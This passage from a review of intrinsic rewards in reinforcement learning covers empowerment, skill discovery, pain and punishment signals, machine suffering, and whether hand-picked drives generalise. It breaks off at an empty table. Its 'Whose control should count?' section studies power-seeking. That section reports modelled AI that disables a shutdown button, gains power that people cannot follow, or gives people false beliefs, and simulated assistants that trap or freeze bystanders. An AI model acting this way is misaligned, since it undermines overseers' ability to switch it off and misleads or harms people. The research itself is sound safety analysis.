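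Guessing the action is easier than predicting the next image, because there are usually few possible actions and an enormous number of possible images. *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning* (Magrans de Abril and Kanai, 2018) uses a prediction model anyway. It measures how widely the predicted next states spread out when the actions are random, then subtracts the prediction error for the action the agent takes. This avoids estimating probabilities, but it assumes that distance is a good measure of how much two states differ, which isn't true of raw pixels.

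### From actions to skills

A single action seldom has much effect, so skill-discovery methods measure control over whole patterns of behaviour. In Diversity Is All You Need, a 2019 method by Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues, the program picks a random label z, the skill, at the start of each episode. The policy receives z as an extra input, and a classifier tries to identify z from the states the agent visits. The main part of the reward is

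r = log₂ q(z | s) − log₂ p(z)

With eight equally likely skills, the agent receives a reward of 3 bits in a state that fully identifies the skill. It therefore learns eight behaviours that the classifier can tell apart, without anyone specifying them. These behaviours may not be useful. Belikov points out that an agent starting at the centre of a disc can assign each skill its own thin slice and stay near the centre, and that a robot can wave its arm in a different pattern for each skill.

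These methods teach an agent what it can do from a given starting point, but to maximise empowerment, a policy must also find the starting points from which it can do the most. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two by training a travelling policy and a skill policy together. In each episode, the travelling policy moves the agent for a while, and then the skill policy carries out a random skill from wherever the agent is. The travelling policy's reward is an estimate of how much information, in bits, the states that follow contain about which skill was chosen.

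In a closed arena, a simulated four-legged "ant" trained this way walked to the centre, where it could move in any direction. The researchers also tested the method in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft with 22 achievements, such as collecting wood and making tools. With no reward from the game, the agent unlocked 7 or 8 achievements per episode. An agent trained for the same amount of time with the best earlier intrinsic reward unlocked about 5.5. The new agent learned to gather materials and to dodge or kill zombies. Early in training, it also built shelters from plants and crafting tables. An agent rewarded only for staying alive didn't learn the more complex crafting.

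### Why rich observations spoil the estimates

In a grid, two outcomes are either the same or different, but with continuous measurements such as joint angles, almost any two outcomes differ slightly. Suppose an agent shifts a sensor reading by a random amount with standard deviation σ, and the sensor adds noise with standard deviation N. If the shift and the noise are both normally distributed, the reading contains ½ log₂(1 + σ²/N²) bits of information about the action. With σ ten times as large as N, that is 3.3 bits. Halving the noise adds almost 1 bit, and the information grows without limit as the noise shrinks. An agent with precise sensors can therefore get as much reward from tiny movements as from crossing a room.

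When Ji and colleagues measured control over all 42 of the ant's variables, one version of their classifier learned to recognise skills from tiny movements. The estimated information was high, but the ant did nothing worthwhile. They had more success when they chose which variables to count. When they counted only a ball's position, the ant walked up to the ball and learned to kick it in different directions. In Crafter they counted only the agent's inventory, because an agent rewarded for control over its own health might learn skills that lower it. But choosing variables brings back much of the work of choosing reward features, which a general measure of control was supposed to avoid.

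Another problem affects estimators that train a network to pick the true next image out of a batch. If the other images come from all over a strategy game, the network can match a picture of a base to a nearly identical picture a few seconds later without using the action. Belikov shows that the estimate then measures how predictable the game is as well as how much the agent controls. To measure only the agent's control, the other images would have to show what could have happened from the same starting point after different actions.

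In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) compared their own estimator of empowerment with four existing ones that they adapted to learn from stored recordings of behaviour. In a maze, one of the four gave nearly every location the highest value it could, another captured only the general pattern, and a third produced values with virtually no upper limit. The researchers' own method adds a little random noise to the agent's actions, so two skills count as clearly different only if their results can still be told apart. Its estimates were highest at junctions and low in dead ends, and in another maze they fell sharply at the entrances to teleporters with random destinations. These results are what one would expect, but nobody can calculate the true values in such environments, so the researchers had to judge maps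 of the estimates by eye.

### Curiosity compared with control

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, compared novelty, information gain and empowerment in a single gridworld with walls, lava that ended the episode, and ice on which the agent could slip. The agent started in a corner room with a narrow exit between walls and lava. The researchers recorded how many states it discovered and how often it died.

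The experiments used two kinds of agent. The Tabular agent received its position and direction as the state, and counted what followed each action. The Dreamer agent, based on the DreamerV3 program, learned its own description of the world from images. Novelty was the negative logarithm of a state's share of all visits, and empowerment was calculated one step ahead. Other rewards added or multiplied information gain and empowerment.

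Over 10,000 steps, the Tabular agent seeking information gain discovered the most states, but it often died by slipping off the ice into lava while learning how the ice behaved. The agent seeking empowerment never died, because it stayed where it started. It had only three actions (turn left, turn right and step forward), so its empowerment could not exceed log₂3, or 1.58 bits, in any cell, and the starting cell already offered that much. For cells it had never visited, its model predicted the same outcomes for every action, so it estimated their empowerment as zero and had no reason to explore. The sum of the two rewards worked better than either alone. With it, the agent explored most of the grid, avoided the ice once it had learned that it couldn't control its movements there, and discovered more states per death.

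The Dreamer agent had a million steps. With empowerment alone, it explored the corner room but never left it. Combining the rewards helped it less than it had helped the Tabular agent.

In a second experiment, Dreamer agents practised with only intrinsic rewards in four kinds of grid, which were harmful or harmless and predictable or random. The researchers then tested them on new layouts with only a task reward. Agents trained with novelty or information gain did best in predictable grids, and agents trained with empowerment did better in random ones. Combinations of these rewards generally did as well as or better than each reward alone. Empowerment agents had settled into a "comfort zone" away from walls and lava in the predictable grids, but kept moving in the random ones, where they could not keep control by standing still.

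The agent seeking information gain kept watching walls that moved at random, although information gain is supposed to ignore noise. This is probably because the Dreamer version measured how much each new image changed the agent's estimate of the current state, not how much the agent learned from it about how the world works. Belikov shows that by this measure every throw of a fair die is worth log₂6, or about 2.6 bits, however many times the agent has seen it thrown. The study is therefore better evidence about this approximation than about information gain in general.

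### Settling in one spot

Empowerment typically fails by keeping the agent in a comfort zone. The reward doesn't shrink with repetition, so an agent that has found a place with many options can stay there forever. Belikov describes one agent that keeps flipping a switch with many settings and another that fills a notebook with random symbols. With two symbols to choose from, each symbol the agent writes adds one bit of control over what the notebook will contain.

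An agent also tends to lose an option by using it. Garg and colleagues found that estimated empowerment rose as the ant approached the ball and fell sharply as soon as the ant kicked it. A robot arm's estimated empowerment fell while it carried a block, because the gripper had to stay closed. An agent rewarded only for empowerment would therefore stay next to the ball instead of kicking it.

Garg and colleagues avoid this by giving each action a bonus based on the highest empowerment reached anywhere in the episode, before or after that action. The agent therefore benefits from visiting a junction and loses nothing by leaving. They also reduce the bonus to zero halfway through training. The method sped up learning or raised success rates in five of nine combinations of task and recorded data, and made little difference in the other four.

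### Whose control should count?

An agent rewarded for its own control has a reason to gather resources, stay alive and stop anyone from limiting its options. AI safety researchers call this power-seeking, and they usually discuss it as a side effect of pursuing other goals. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli suggesting that most reward functions favour keeping many options open. An empowerment reward makes this the agent's goal. Ji and colleagues present resource gathering and survival skills as successes in Crafter, but a safety researcher would also expect them from a power-seeking agent. These skills are harmless in a game without people, and a reward that counts only a few variables over a short period gives an agent less reason to seek power in general. But such limits become harder to maintain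 as designers make agents more capable and general.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) names power-seeking as a key safety risk and, in response, proposes rewarding an AI for the control that people have. The AI doesn't need to know what someone wants. For example, unlocking a door gives them an extra option whether or not they go through it. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models. The assistant completes the obvious parts of a task, uses the model's own uncertainty to detect the next important decision, and leaves that decision to the person.

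Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, argue that channel capacity is the wrong measure of human power, since an AI maximising it would offer people as many options as possible, even if they couldn't cope with them. They start instead with C, the discounted probability that a person would reach a given goal if they had it. They recommend squaring C, adding up the squares for all possible goals and taking the logarithm:

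I = log₂( C₁² + C₂² + … )

Someone who can always reach any one of four goals has log₂4 = 2 bits of power. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, their power falls to log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0. People make mistakes with a very long menu, which lowers each C, so the best menu has a limited length.

To combine several people's power, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives the most weight to those who have the least. In its simplest version,

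P = −log₂( 2^(−I₁) + 2^(−I₂) + … )

Two people with 2 bits of power each have a combined score of 1. If the AI reduces one of them to 0 bits, the score drops below 0 no matter how much power it gives the other.

Heitzig and Potham use simple models to work out how an AI rewarded for increasing human power would probably behave. It would commit itself in advance to following certain commands, so that people could plan around it. If people made mistakes 10% of the time, it would typically ask them to confirm an order once. It would usually leave a pause button working but disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. They also expect that it might gain power faster than people do, for example by making discoveries that only it could understand, and might give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them cooperate. They aren't sure that these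 effects are undesirable, since the AI would cause them only when they increased its measure of human power. But an AI that can't be permanently switched off is most dangerous when that measure is wrong. The paper has no experiments, and they call for independent attempts to find flaws in the approach.

Yang and colleagues tested a simpler version of the idea, which rewards an assistant for the empowerment of one user, to see how it affects a bystander. In 400 random layouts of a five-by-five grid, a user and a bystander each walked towards their own goals while an assistant moved boxes. The researchers trained one assistant to increase the user's empowerment over three steps and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted the layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

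| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost control: empowering the user | Bystander lost control: inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant meant to empower the user stayed on the bystander's goal. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them didn't help the user. These rates show that empowering one person often takes control away from another, though they don't measure how much control the bystanders lost.

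When the assistant was most capable, empowering the user was still safer for bystanders than inferring the user's goal, although the differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander to remove a source of interference. The empowering assistant had less reason to do this, because its estimate of the user's empowerment assumed that the bystander would move at random. Part of its advantage may therefore depend on how the researchers calculated empowerment.

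The researchers then rewarded an assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this reward in 106 layouts where empowering only the user had reduced the bystander's control. It increased the bystander's control in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. The assistant also had to know which actions the bystander could take, which would be harder with a crowd of strangers. And someone had to decide how much each person's control should count.

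## How is pain turned into a reward signal?

Unlike rewards for novelty and empowerment, which encourage an agent to seek things out, a pain signal should teach it to avoid damage. Damage is harder to learn about by trial and error because some mistakes destroy the agent.

The word "pain" covers four things that can occur separately. Suppose a robot's hand touches a hot stove. Nociception is the detection of the heat, when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. A reflex pulls the hand back. A negative reward makes the learning algorithm less likely to choose the same actions again. Felt pain is the experience a person would have in the robot's place. A robot with only the reflex doesn't learn to avoid the stove, while one with only the negative reward has to learn to pull its hand away.

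*A Computational Framework for Understanding the Impact of Prior Experiences* quotes the standard medical definition of pain as an unpleasant experience associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembling such an experience. Under this definition, a sensor that detects damage isn't enough for pain, and a person can still be in pain after an injury has healed. Seymour argues in *Pain* that the core function of pain is to direct behaviour away from harm, both immediately and in the long run. Designers of artificial agents mostly try to copy this function.

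Some engineers copy the biological pain sensor, or nociceptor. In *Self-reconfigurable Multifunctional Memristive Nociceptor for Intelligent Robotics*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024) built a pressure-sensing circuit that, like a nociceptor, ignores weak stimuli, doesn't adapt to strong ones, and becomes more sensitive after a stimulus strong enough to cause injury. A pain signal can trigger a reflex, inform the agent's choices or reduce its reward. In *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017) noted that roboticists had mostly used nociception to trigger preprogrammed movements. Their own robot received nociception as part of the state it learned from, and a separate negative reward as punishment.

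### Subtracting damage from the task reward

The simplest design subtracts a penalty:

r = r_task − λd

Here d is the measured damage and λ is the amount of task reward that one unit of damage cancels out. Suppose a delivery robot can take three routes, and λ is 1.

| Route | Task reward | Damage | Task reward minus damage | Within a damage limit of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 5 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
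| Gravel | 8 | 3 | 5 | Yes |
| Stairs | 20 | 8 | 12 | No |

With one summed reward, the robot takes the stairs, because the large gain outweighs the damage. If the designer raises λ to 3, the totals become 2, −1 and −4, and the robot takes the pavement. But if a customer then offers 40 for a delivery by the stairs, that route has a total of 40 − 24 = 16, and the robot takes it again.

If the robot predicts damage separately from reward, a designer can rule out every route whose predicted damage is above a limit and let the robot pick the most rewarding of the rest. With a limit of 3, it takes the gravel, however much the customer offers for the stairs. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* gives being able to limit losses in this way as a reason for an animal or robot to have a separate punishment system.

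A limit on damage would make the robot refuse the stairs even to deliver urgent medicine. A limit on damage per delivery also allows unlimited damage over many deliveries, and a limit on average damage allows a 1% chance of damage worth 100, because the average is only 1.

### Learning about punishment separately

In *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* (2017), Elfwing and Seymour proposed MaxPain, an algorithm that learns what to do and what not to do in parallel. It splits each reward into a positive part, r⁺, and a negative part, r⁻. A reward of 2 gives r⁺ = 2 and r⁻ = 0, while a reward of −2 gives r⁺ = 0 and r⁻ = −2. The agent then learns two estimates for every action a in every state s. After each step, it moves them towards these targets:

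Q⁺(s, a): r⁺ + γ max Q⁺(s′, a′)

Q⁻(s, a): r⁻ + γ min Q⁻(s′, a′)

Q⁺ is the usual estimate, which assumes that the agent will choose the most rewarding action a′ in the next state s′, while Q⁻ assumes that it will choose the most painful one. This assumption spreads warnings much further. Suppose falling into a pit gives −1 and everything else gives 0. If the agent learned about punishment with max, standing next to the pit would have a value of 0, because the agent can always step away. Only the last step into the pit would have a negative value. With min and γ = 0.9, the cell next to the pit is worth −1, the next cell out −0.9 and the one after that −0.81, so the agent can start to avoid the pit from several steps away.

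In *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, Wang and Uchibe (2024) tested how negative rewards spread through an agent's estimates in a small grid and a chain of states. The rewards spread when the agent used min or a softened version of it, but not effectively when it used max or a plain average.

MaxPain scales the two estimates and combines them to choose an action, so a large enough gain can still outweigh the predicted pain. A later version, Deep MaxPain, combines policies instead:

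π(a | s) = w π⁺(a | s) + (1 − w) π_avoid(a | s)

The policy π⁺ favours reward, π_avoid favours actions with little predicted pain, and w sets the balance between them. If w is 0.5, and π⁺ always takes the stairs while π_avoid never does, the robot takes them half the time. Doubling the reward doesn't change this, because π⁺ already chooses the stairs every time. The mixture limits the influence of reward, but taking the stairs half the time still damages the robot badly. Learning the two policies separately allows a hard limit to be added but doesn't impose one itself.

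Elfwing and Seymour tested MaxPain in a gridworld and in a version of a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. They report faster early learning and much safer behaviour. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, tested a newer version on a simulated wheeled robot in three mazes. The robot received 5 for reaching the goal and lost 0.5 for each collision. If these were summed into one reward, ignoring discounting, it could collide nine times on the way to the goal and still end with a positive total. An agent that learned from this sum in the standard way took the longest routes and collided most often.

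The newer version lets each policy influence the other during learning. The reward-seeking policy becomes

π⁺(a | s) ∝ π_avoid(a | s) · exp(ηQ⁺(s, a))

where ∝ means "proportional to" and η sets how strongly predicted reward counts. Suppose expected reward alone favours a shortcut over a detour by 3 to 1, so the robot would take the shortcut 75% of the time. If π_avoid gives the shortcut a probability of 0.1 and the detour 0.9, the products are 0.3 and 0.9, and the robot takes the shortcut only 25% of the time.

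The policies became overconfident before they had learned much, and the punishment estimates then failed to spread. The researchers therefore blended each policy with a uniform distribution. The best blend in the mazes was 60% uniform, which would raise the shortcut's probability in the example from 25% to 61%. The agent learned slightly more slowly at first than the previous version of Deep MaxPain, but its collision rates were steadier. Wang and Uchibe distinguish this approach from methods that impose an explicit safety limit, because it needs some collisions to learn from. Collisions are acceptable in a simulator, but less so for a robot working near people.

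### Learning to fear what comes before a catastrophe

An agent can also forget what it has learned about danger. A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that estimates the value of each action and trains on a store of recent experience. Once the agent rarely has accidents, examples of them disappear from the store. Later training can then change the network's estimates for dangerous states until the agent has another accident. Larger penalties don't solve this, because the network forgets them too. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) address the problem in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* by training a second network, the fear model F, to predict whether a catastrophe is close.

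Whenever the agent has a catastrophe, the program saves the last few states before it in a permanent danger list. The number of states is called the fear radius. Earlier states go into a safe list. The fear model trains on equal numbers from both lists, so it keeps seeing dangerous states however rare they have become. Its output is a probability between 0 and 1, which the program subtracts from the DQN's usual target after multiplying it by a fear factor λ:

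target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

If λ is 0.5 and the fear model predicts an 80% chance that the next state will lead to catastrophe, the penalty is 0.4. The agent receives this penalty before anything bad has happened.

Adventure Seeker is a simple game designed to expose the problem. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves about 0.01 left or right at each step, with some random error. The reward at each step equals the position, so the player does best near the top, but going past either end is fatal. The solution is to move right when below some position and left when above it. An ordinary DQN soon learned this, then drifted into always moving right and kept dying periodically throughout training. With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent stopped dying within 14 episodes. Showing the ordinary DQN its past catastrophes more often didn't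 help, so the early warning seems to matter as well as the memory of catastrophes.

The right radius depends on how quickly the agent can get out of trouble. When balancing a pole on a cart, some agents with a radius of 5 kept failing because five steps before the pole fell, it was already too late to save it. A radius of 20 worked better. Lipton and colleagues also tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. The fear penalty raised the score in all three. It reduced deaths in Asteroids, but in Seaquest the agents died about as often as they did without it. The researchers suggest that the Seaquest agents may have traded lives for points, as one would expect when the penalty and the score are combined in one sum.

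The fear penalty generally lacks the potential-based form that leaves the best policy unchanged, so it can make an agent too cautious. Lipton and colleagues prove that if task rewards are between 0 and 1 and an ideal agent would spend at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, fear reduces the best achievable average reward by at most λε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. With λ = 40, as in Adventure Seeker, the limit is 0.4, which guarantees little. The proof also assumes an accurate fear model, although a second result shows that the loss from errors shrinks as the model sees more data. Someone must also specify which events count as catastrophes, and the agent must either survive a few of them or be replaceable.

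### Robots that detect damage

Johannes Kuehn and Sami Haddadin described an artificial nervous system for robots in 2017. Artificial neurons in a mechanical model of skin converted the force of a collision into spikes. The frequency of the spikes indicated how severe the collision was, and the robot responded with one of several reflexes. The system in *Self healable neuromorphic memtransistor elements for decentralized sensory signal processing in robotics* could also learn. Sixteen artificial nociceptors sent punishment signals to a robot arm, which came to associate harmful pressure and heat with an escape movement.

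In *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes*, Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026) studied how a robot arm should pull away from painful contact. They covered an industrial arm with ten pressure pads and converted the rise in pressure, in hectopascals (hPa), into a "pain gain" between 0 and 1. The gain is 0 below 6 hPa, rises to 0.35 at 12 hPa and reaches 1 at 20 hPa. The value of 0.35 comes from an earlier experiment on people, in which a moderately painful stimulus bent the elbow by about 2.3° and a stronger one by 6.5° (2.3/6.5 ≈ 0.35).

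They compared three reflexes. The first always moved the same four joints by the same amount. The second imitated human reflexes, so the movement depended on where and how hard someone touched the arm. The third moved the touched pad directly away from the contact. Fifteen people tried all three and rated the fixed movement highest for feeling safe, human-like and natural. They rated the third reflex the most appropriate response to touch, and the reflex modelled on humans did not score highest on any measure. The researchers suggest that people value being able to predict what a robot will do. The study was small and measured people's impressions rather than how much damage each reflex prevented. The arm also received no reward and learned nothing from the touches, returning to its task after each one.

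Reflexes and penalties mostly deal with sudden events, but machines also wear out gradually. Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, considers an agent that has only one body and can't find out how fast it wears without wearing it out. The agent divides its time between activities. For each one it remembers how much output the activity gave, ŷ, and how strong the nociceptive signal was, ĉ. It then chooses the shares of time a₁, a₂ and so on that maximise

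a₁ŷ₁ + a₂ŷ₂ + … subject to a₁ĉ₁ + a₂ĉ₂ + … ≤ τ

Here the agent must keep its average nociceptive signal at or below a ceiling, τ, rather than trade pain off against reward. If kneeling produces a signal of 0.6, standing produces 0.2 and τ is 0.38, the agent can kneel at most 45% of the time, however much reward kneeling earns.

The ceiling works only if the agent remembers the signal, because the signal is present only during the harmful activity. An agent that forgets quickly will switch to something else, treat the first activity as harmless again and go back to it. Maass simulated the knees of 2,000 floor layers, basing the wear on published measurements.

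| Simulated worker | Mean age when work ends | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Works at full effort | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Has the signal and remembers it | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Spares the knee from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |

The signal added 4.4 years, but only about one year for a worker who forgot it after each day. Overall, 69.3% of the knees lasted longer and none wore out sooner. Sparing the knee from the start added more years but gave less output, and it requires knowing in advance which work is gentle.

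These gains are large partly because the baseline is a worker with no knowledge of wear. When Maass first trained agents on many bodies, so that they had already learned a sensible schedule, the signal added only 0.65 years and reduced output. In another simulation, the signal kept a care robot in service for 323 months instead of 51, though memory reduced the total by 34 months. A simulated rover gained little. Maass concludes that the signal is useful when damage is hard to predict for an individual body, easy to avoid and serious if ignored. A nociceptive channel may therefore do little for a mass-produced robot whose maker already knows when its joints fail.

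### When the signal is too strong or doesn't stop

An agent may do nothing if the penalty is too strong. If λ is 6 for the delivery robot, even taking the pavement is worth 5 − 6 = −1, so the robot does better by staying at home. *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (Mahajan, 2025) describes the same conflict in people and simulated agents, whose learned tendency to withdraw from threats makes them safer but less efficient. The thesis proposes varying the strength of this tendency according to how uncertain the outcome is.

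Avoiding pain can also prevent an agent from finding out that it has recovered. Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour (2026), in *Homeostasis after injury*, model someone who doesn't know whether an injury has healed. The person's belief b is the probability of still being injured. Each action has a value that depends on the truth:

| Action | Value if injured | Value if healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Do something demanding | −400 | 100 |
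| Rest | 100 | −100 |
| Test the injury, for example by putting weight on a leg | −4 | 0 |

If the person had to choose immediately between activity and rest, activity would be better when b is below about 0.29. At b = 0.5, activity is worth −150 on average and rest is worth 0. Testing at this point loses 2 on average but can prevent a much larger loss, so the best policy is to keep testing until it is clear enough which to choose. The model explains why people prod and stretch injuries even though it hurts.

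The researchers then simulated 1,000 episodes with a person who had already healed. They added the option of waiting, which carries almost no penalty but provides much weaker evidence than testing the leg. When the penalty for testing an injured leg was 4, the person tested, found out that the injury had healed and usually returned to activity. When it was 16, the person preferred to wait, the false belief in an injury lasted much longer, and more episodes ended in unnecessary rest. Testing would have carried no penalty because the leg was healthy, but someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of injury expects a penalty of 8.

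Mahajan and colleagues treat the belief in injury as lasting pain and the expected penalty for testing it as momentary pain. In their model, stronger momentary pain can cause lasting pain by discouraging the person from gathering evidence. They present this as one possible route to chronic pain and haven't yet fitted the model to data from patients or animals. They also chose the values in the table somewhat arbitrarily. The same problem could still affect a robot that stops using a joint after a false alarm. *Neural Associative Skill Memories for safer robotics and modelling human sensorimotor repertoires* suggests a partial alternative. Its method detects faults by comparing a robot's sensations during familiar movements with what it has learned to expect, so ordinary use provides evidence about damage.

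Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, built an agent that infers its own pain. It lives in a grid of seven by seven cells and looks for food. Its reward is

r = happiness − w₄ · (probability of being in pain)

In the simplest version, happiness is a multiple of the reward for food. In others, it also depends on what the agent expected or on a level it aspires to. The agent counts a negative happiness value as a harmful sensation and any other value as harmless, then updates its estimate of the probability that it is in pain. With the "normal" settings, that estimate is about 22% before any evidence. One harmful sensation raises it to 70%, and one harmless sensation lowers it to 6%.

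With the "chronic" settings, harmful sensations are equally likely whether or not the agent is in pain, so no sensation can change its estimate, which stays at about 78% for its whole life.

The researchers searched for the weights that led to the most time on the food, as in the optimal reward problem. These are the results for the simplest version in a world where the food moved every 1,250 steps:

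| Agent | Steps on the food, out of 5,000 |
|---|---|
| No pain | 1,587 |
| Normal pain | 3,102 |
| Chronic pain | 4,143 |

The chronic agent did best, though its pain carried no information about its situation. With the weights from the search, its reward was about −0.7 everywhere except on the food, where it was about 0. This is nearly the same as the step penalty that Sowerby and colleagues found to speed up learning. The persistent pain helped by pushing the agent to explore rather than by signalling damage.

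In the version where happiness also depended on expectations, the best chronic agent again found more food than the best normal one. The researchers call the reward "well-being", and the chronic agent's lifetime total was negative while the normal agent's was positive. They compare the reward's brief return to zero at the food with the relief that drives addiction. Chronic settings with badly chosen weights also produced the worst agents in this version, so the method was fragile. If an agent can end the episode early, a constant penalty can make doing so the best policy.

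### Could a negative reward be suffering?

Petrowski and Gašić say that their "chronic pain" isn't clinical pain. Maass writes that nothing in the model is affective, and Babayeva and colleagues distinguish artificial nociception from subjective pain. These statements show what the researchers meant to build, but whether such a system could feel anything is a philosophical question.

Thomas (2025), in *Qualia Optimization*, sets out the main positions on whether a computer could be in pain. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, including what causes it and how it affects behaviour and other mental states. On this view, a computer could be in pain if some process in it played the same role as pain in a person. Thomas points out that functionalism implies the computer feels anything only if we also assume that systems in the same functional state have similar experiences. Dualists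 hold that the mind is distinct from the body, and would probably say that a computer lacks whatever non-physical ingredient a mind needs.

Even with that assumption, suffering may not depend on whether the reward is negative. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so an agent that receives 0 normally and −1 for damage has the same best policy as one that receives 1 normally and 0 for damage. It would be strange if only the first agent could suffer.

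Thomas considers the reward prediction error, which plays a role similar to dopamine's. If this similarity extends to experience, an agent might feel something like pleasure when an outcome is better than expected. The prediction error also avoids the sign problem. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every reward raises every value by 10, and once the agent has learned the new values, its prediction errors are the same as before. But a perfectly predicted punishment produces no error when it arrives, whereas an injection still hurts a person who knows it is coming.

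Human pain also does much more than lower a value estimate. It takes over attention and disturbs sleep and mood, and people dread and remember it. A functionalist could reasonably say that a table of numbers for a 49-cell grid has too little of this to be in pain. By the same reasoning, the possibility that an agent is in pain becomes harder to dismiss as designers add memory, beliefs about injury and signals that affect everything the agent does. Replacing the penalty with a ceiling, as Maass does, wouldn't clearly remove this concern, because the signal would still have much the same function.

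The number of agents matters too. Petrowski and Gašić tested 312,130 reward functions in each of two kinds of world and simulated 300 lives per function, or about 94 million lives per world. If there were even a very small chance that such an agent could suffer, the expected harm might not be small, but nobody knows how to estimate that chance, and it could be zero.

Thomas proposes acting on the possibility anyway, by treating the quality of an agent's experience as a second objective alongside its performance. This requires a measure of experience, and nobody can check whether a given measure is right. If the measure were positive prediction errors, for example, a designer could raise the score by giving the agent very low initial expectations, so that almost everything turned out better than it predicted. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger went further and called for a ban until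 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. Such a ban would not require a measure of experience, but someone would still have to decide which pain signals risk creating consciousness.

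## Do hand-picked drives work beyond the tasks they were picked for?

A designer who picks an intrinsic reward (often called a drive, in a looser sense than Hull's) is guessing which behaviour will be useful. Designers who add a novelty bonus are guessing that whatever is worth finding lies somewhere the agent hasn't been. Those who reward empowerment are guessing that the agent will need its options later, and those who penalise damage are guessing that it will need its body. The agent learns a new task faster if the guess is right for that task, but otherwise it spends effort on behaviour that doesn't help and can do worse than it would have with no intrinsic reward.

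An intrinsic reward may work only with a particular task, learning algorithm, or representation of what the agent observes. For example, a bonus for new screens may fail in a new game because exploring doesn't raise the score there. In the same game, it may add nothing to a better learning algorithm, which would have found the points anyway. It may also fail because a moving camera makes every screen look new. If an experiment changes the game, the algorithm and the input together, researchers can't tell which change made the bonus fail.

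### Flipping the score

Researchers sometimes train an agent on intrinsic reward alone and then judge it by a game score it never saw. Song, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Mega-Reward* that this may not be a well-defined test. If points became penalties, the same agent would probably do worse than one acting at random.

The eleven-cell corridor shows why. Suppose a novelty bonus has taught an agent to walk to the far end every time, while a random agent gets there in 1 of 1,024 episodes. Leaving discounting aside, these are their average task rewards:

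| Reward at the far end | Agent trained on novelty alone | Random agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.001 |
| Average of the two versions | 0 | 0 |

Any other agent that ignored the task reward would also average 0 over the two versions.

Some theorists have studied the same symmetry across all tasks. Legg–Hutter intelligence, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, averages an agent's reward over every environment a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns an agent that minimises reward into one that maximises it, so scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) allows negative rewards and proves that, if the measure of simplicity has certain symmetries, every agent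 that ignores reward scores 0.

So no intrinsic reward can be useful by itself across all possible tasks. But people don't set opposite tasks equally often. Hardly anyone wants an agent to lose a game quickly or a robot to break its own arm, and an intrinsic reward only has to suit the tasks people care about. The argument also applies only to agents that never use the task reward. An agent that has learned the way to the end of the corridor can use the same knowledge to stay away once it finds out that it loses a point there.

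In Song and colleagues' experiments, how well an intrinsic reward worked varied widely even among ordinary games. They rewarded agents for gaining control over objects on the screen, including indirect control, such as using a bat to steer a ball. They compared this with six other intrinsic rewards in 18 Atari games, with the score hidden from the agents. Their reward did best in 13 games, prediction error in two, random network distillation in two and empowerment in one. In Kung-Fu Master, prediction error scored 3,042 and control over objects only 352. Compared with PPO trained on the actual score, the new reward did much better in eight games, about as well in two and worse in the other eight.

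A high score in such a test can also be a coincidence. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) say in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* that this kind of test works for a game like Mario, where the player moves in one direction, but may fail in a world with many possible tasks.

### From one game to sixty

Most designers add a novelty bonus to the task reward, so the task reward still shapes what the agent learns. For several years they tuned these bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge and reported their main successes there. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested whether the gains carried over to 60 Atari games. The work first appeared at a conference in 2020, so its agents are old by current standards, but they differed only in how they explored.

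Every agent used Rainbow, a learning program that combines several improvements to the DQN, and played 200 million frames of each game. The researchers tested four bonuses: pseudo-counts from two different density models, random network distillation, and prediction error with inverse-dynamics features. They compared these with two methods that use no bonus. In ε-greedy exploration, the agent takes the action it values most but, with a small probability ε, picks one at random. Noisy networks add random variation to the network's weights. Following the usual practice, the researchers chose the size of each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and kept it for the other games.

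| Game | ε-greedy | Random network distillation | Pseudo-counts (older density model) | Noisy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
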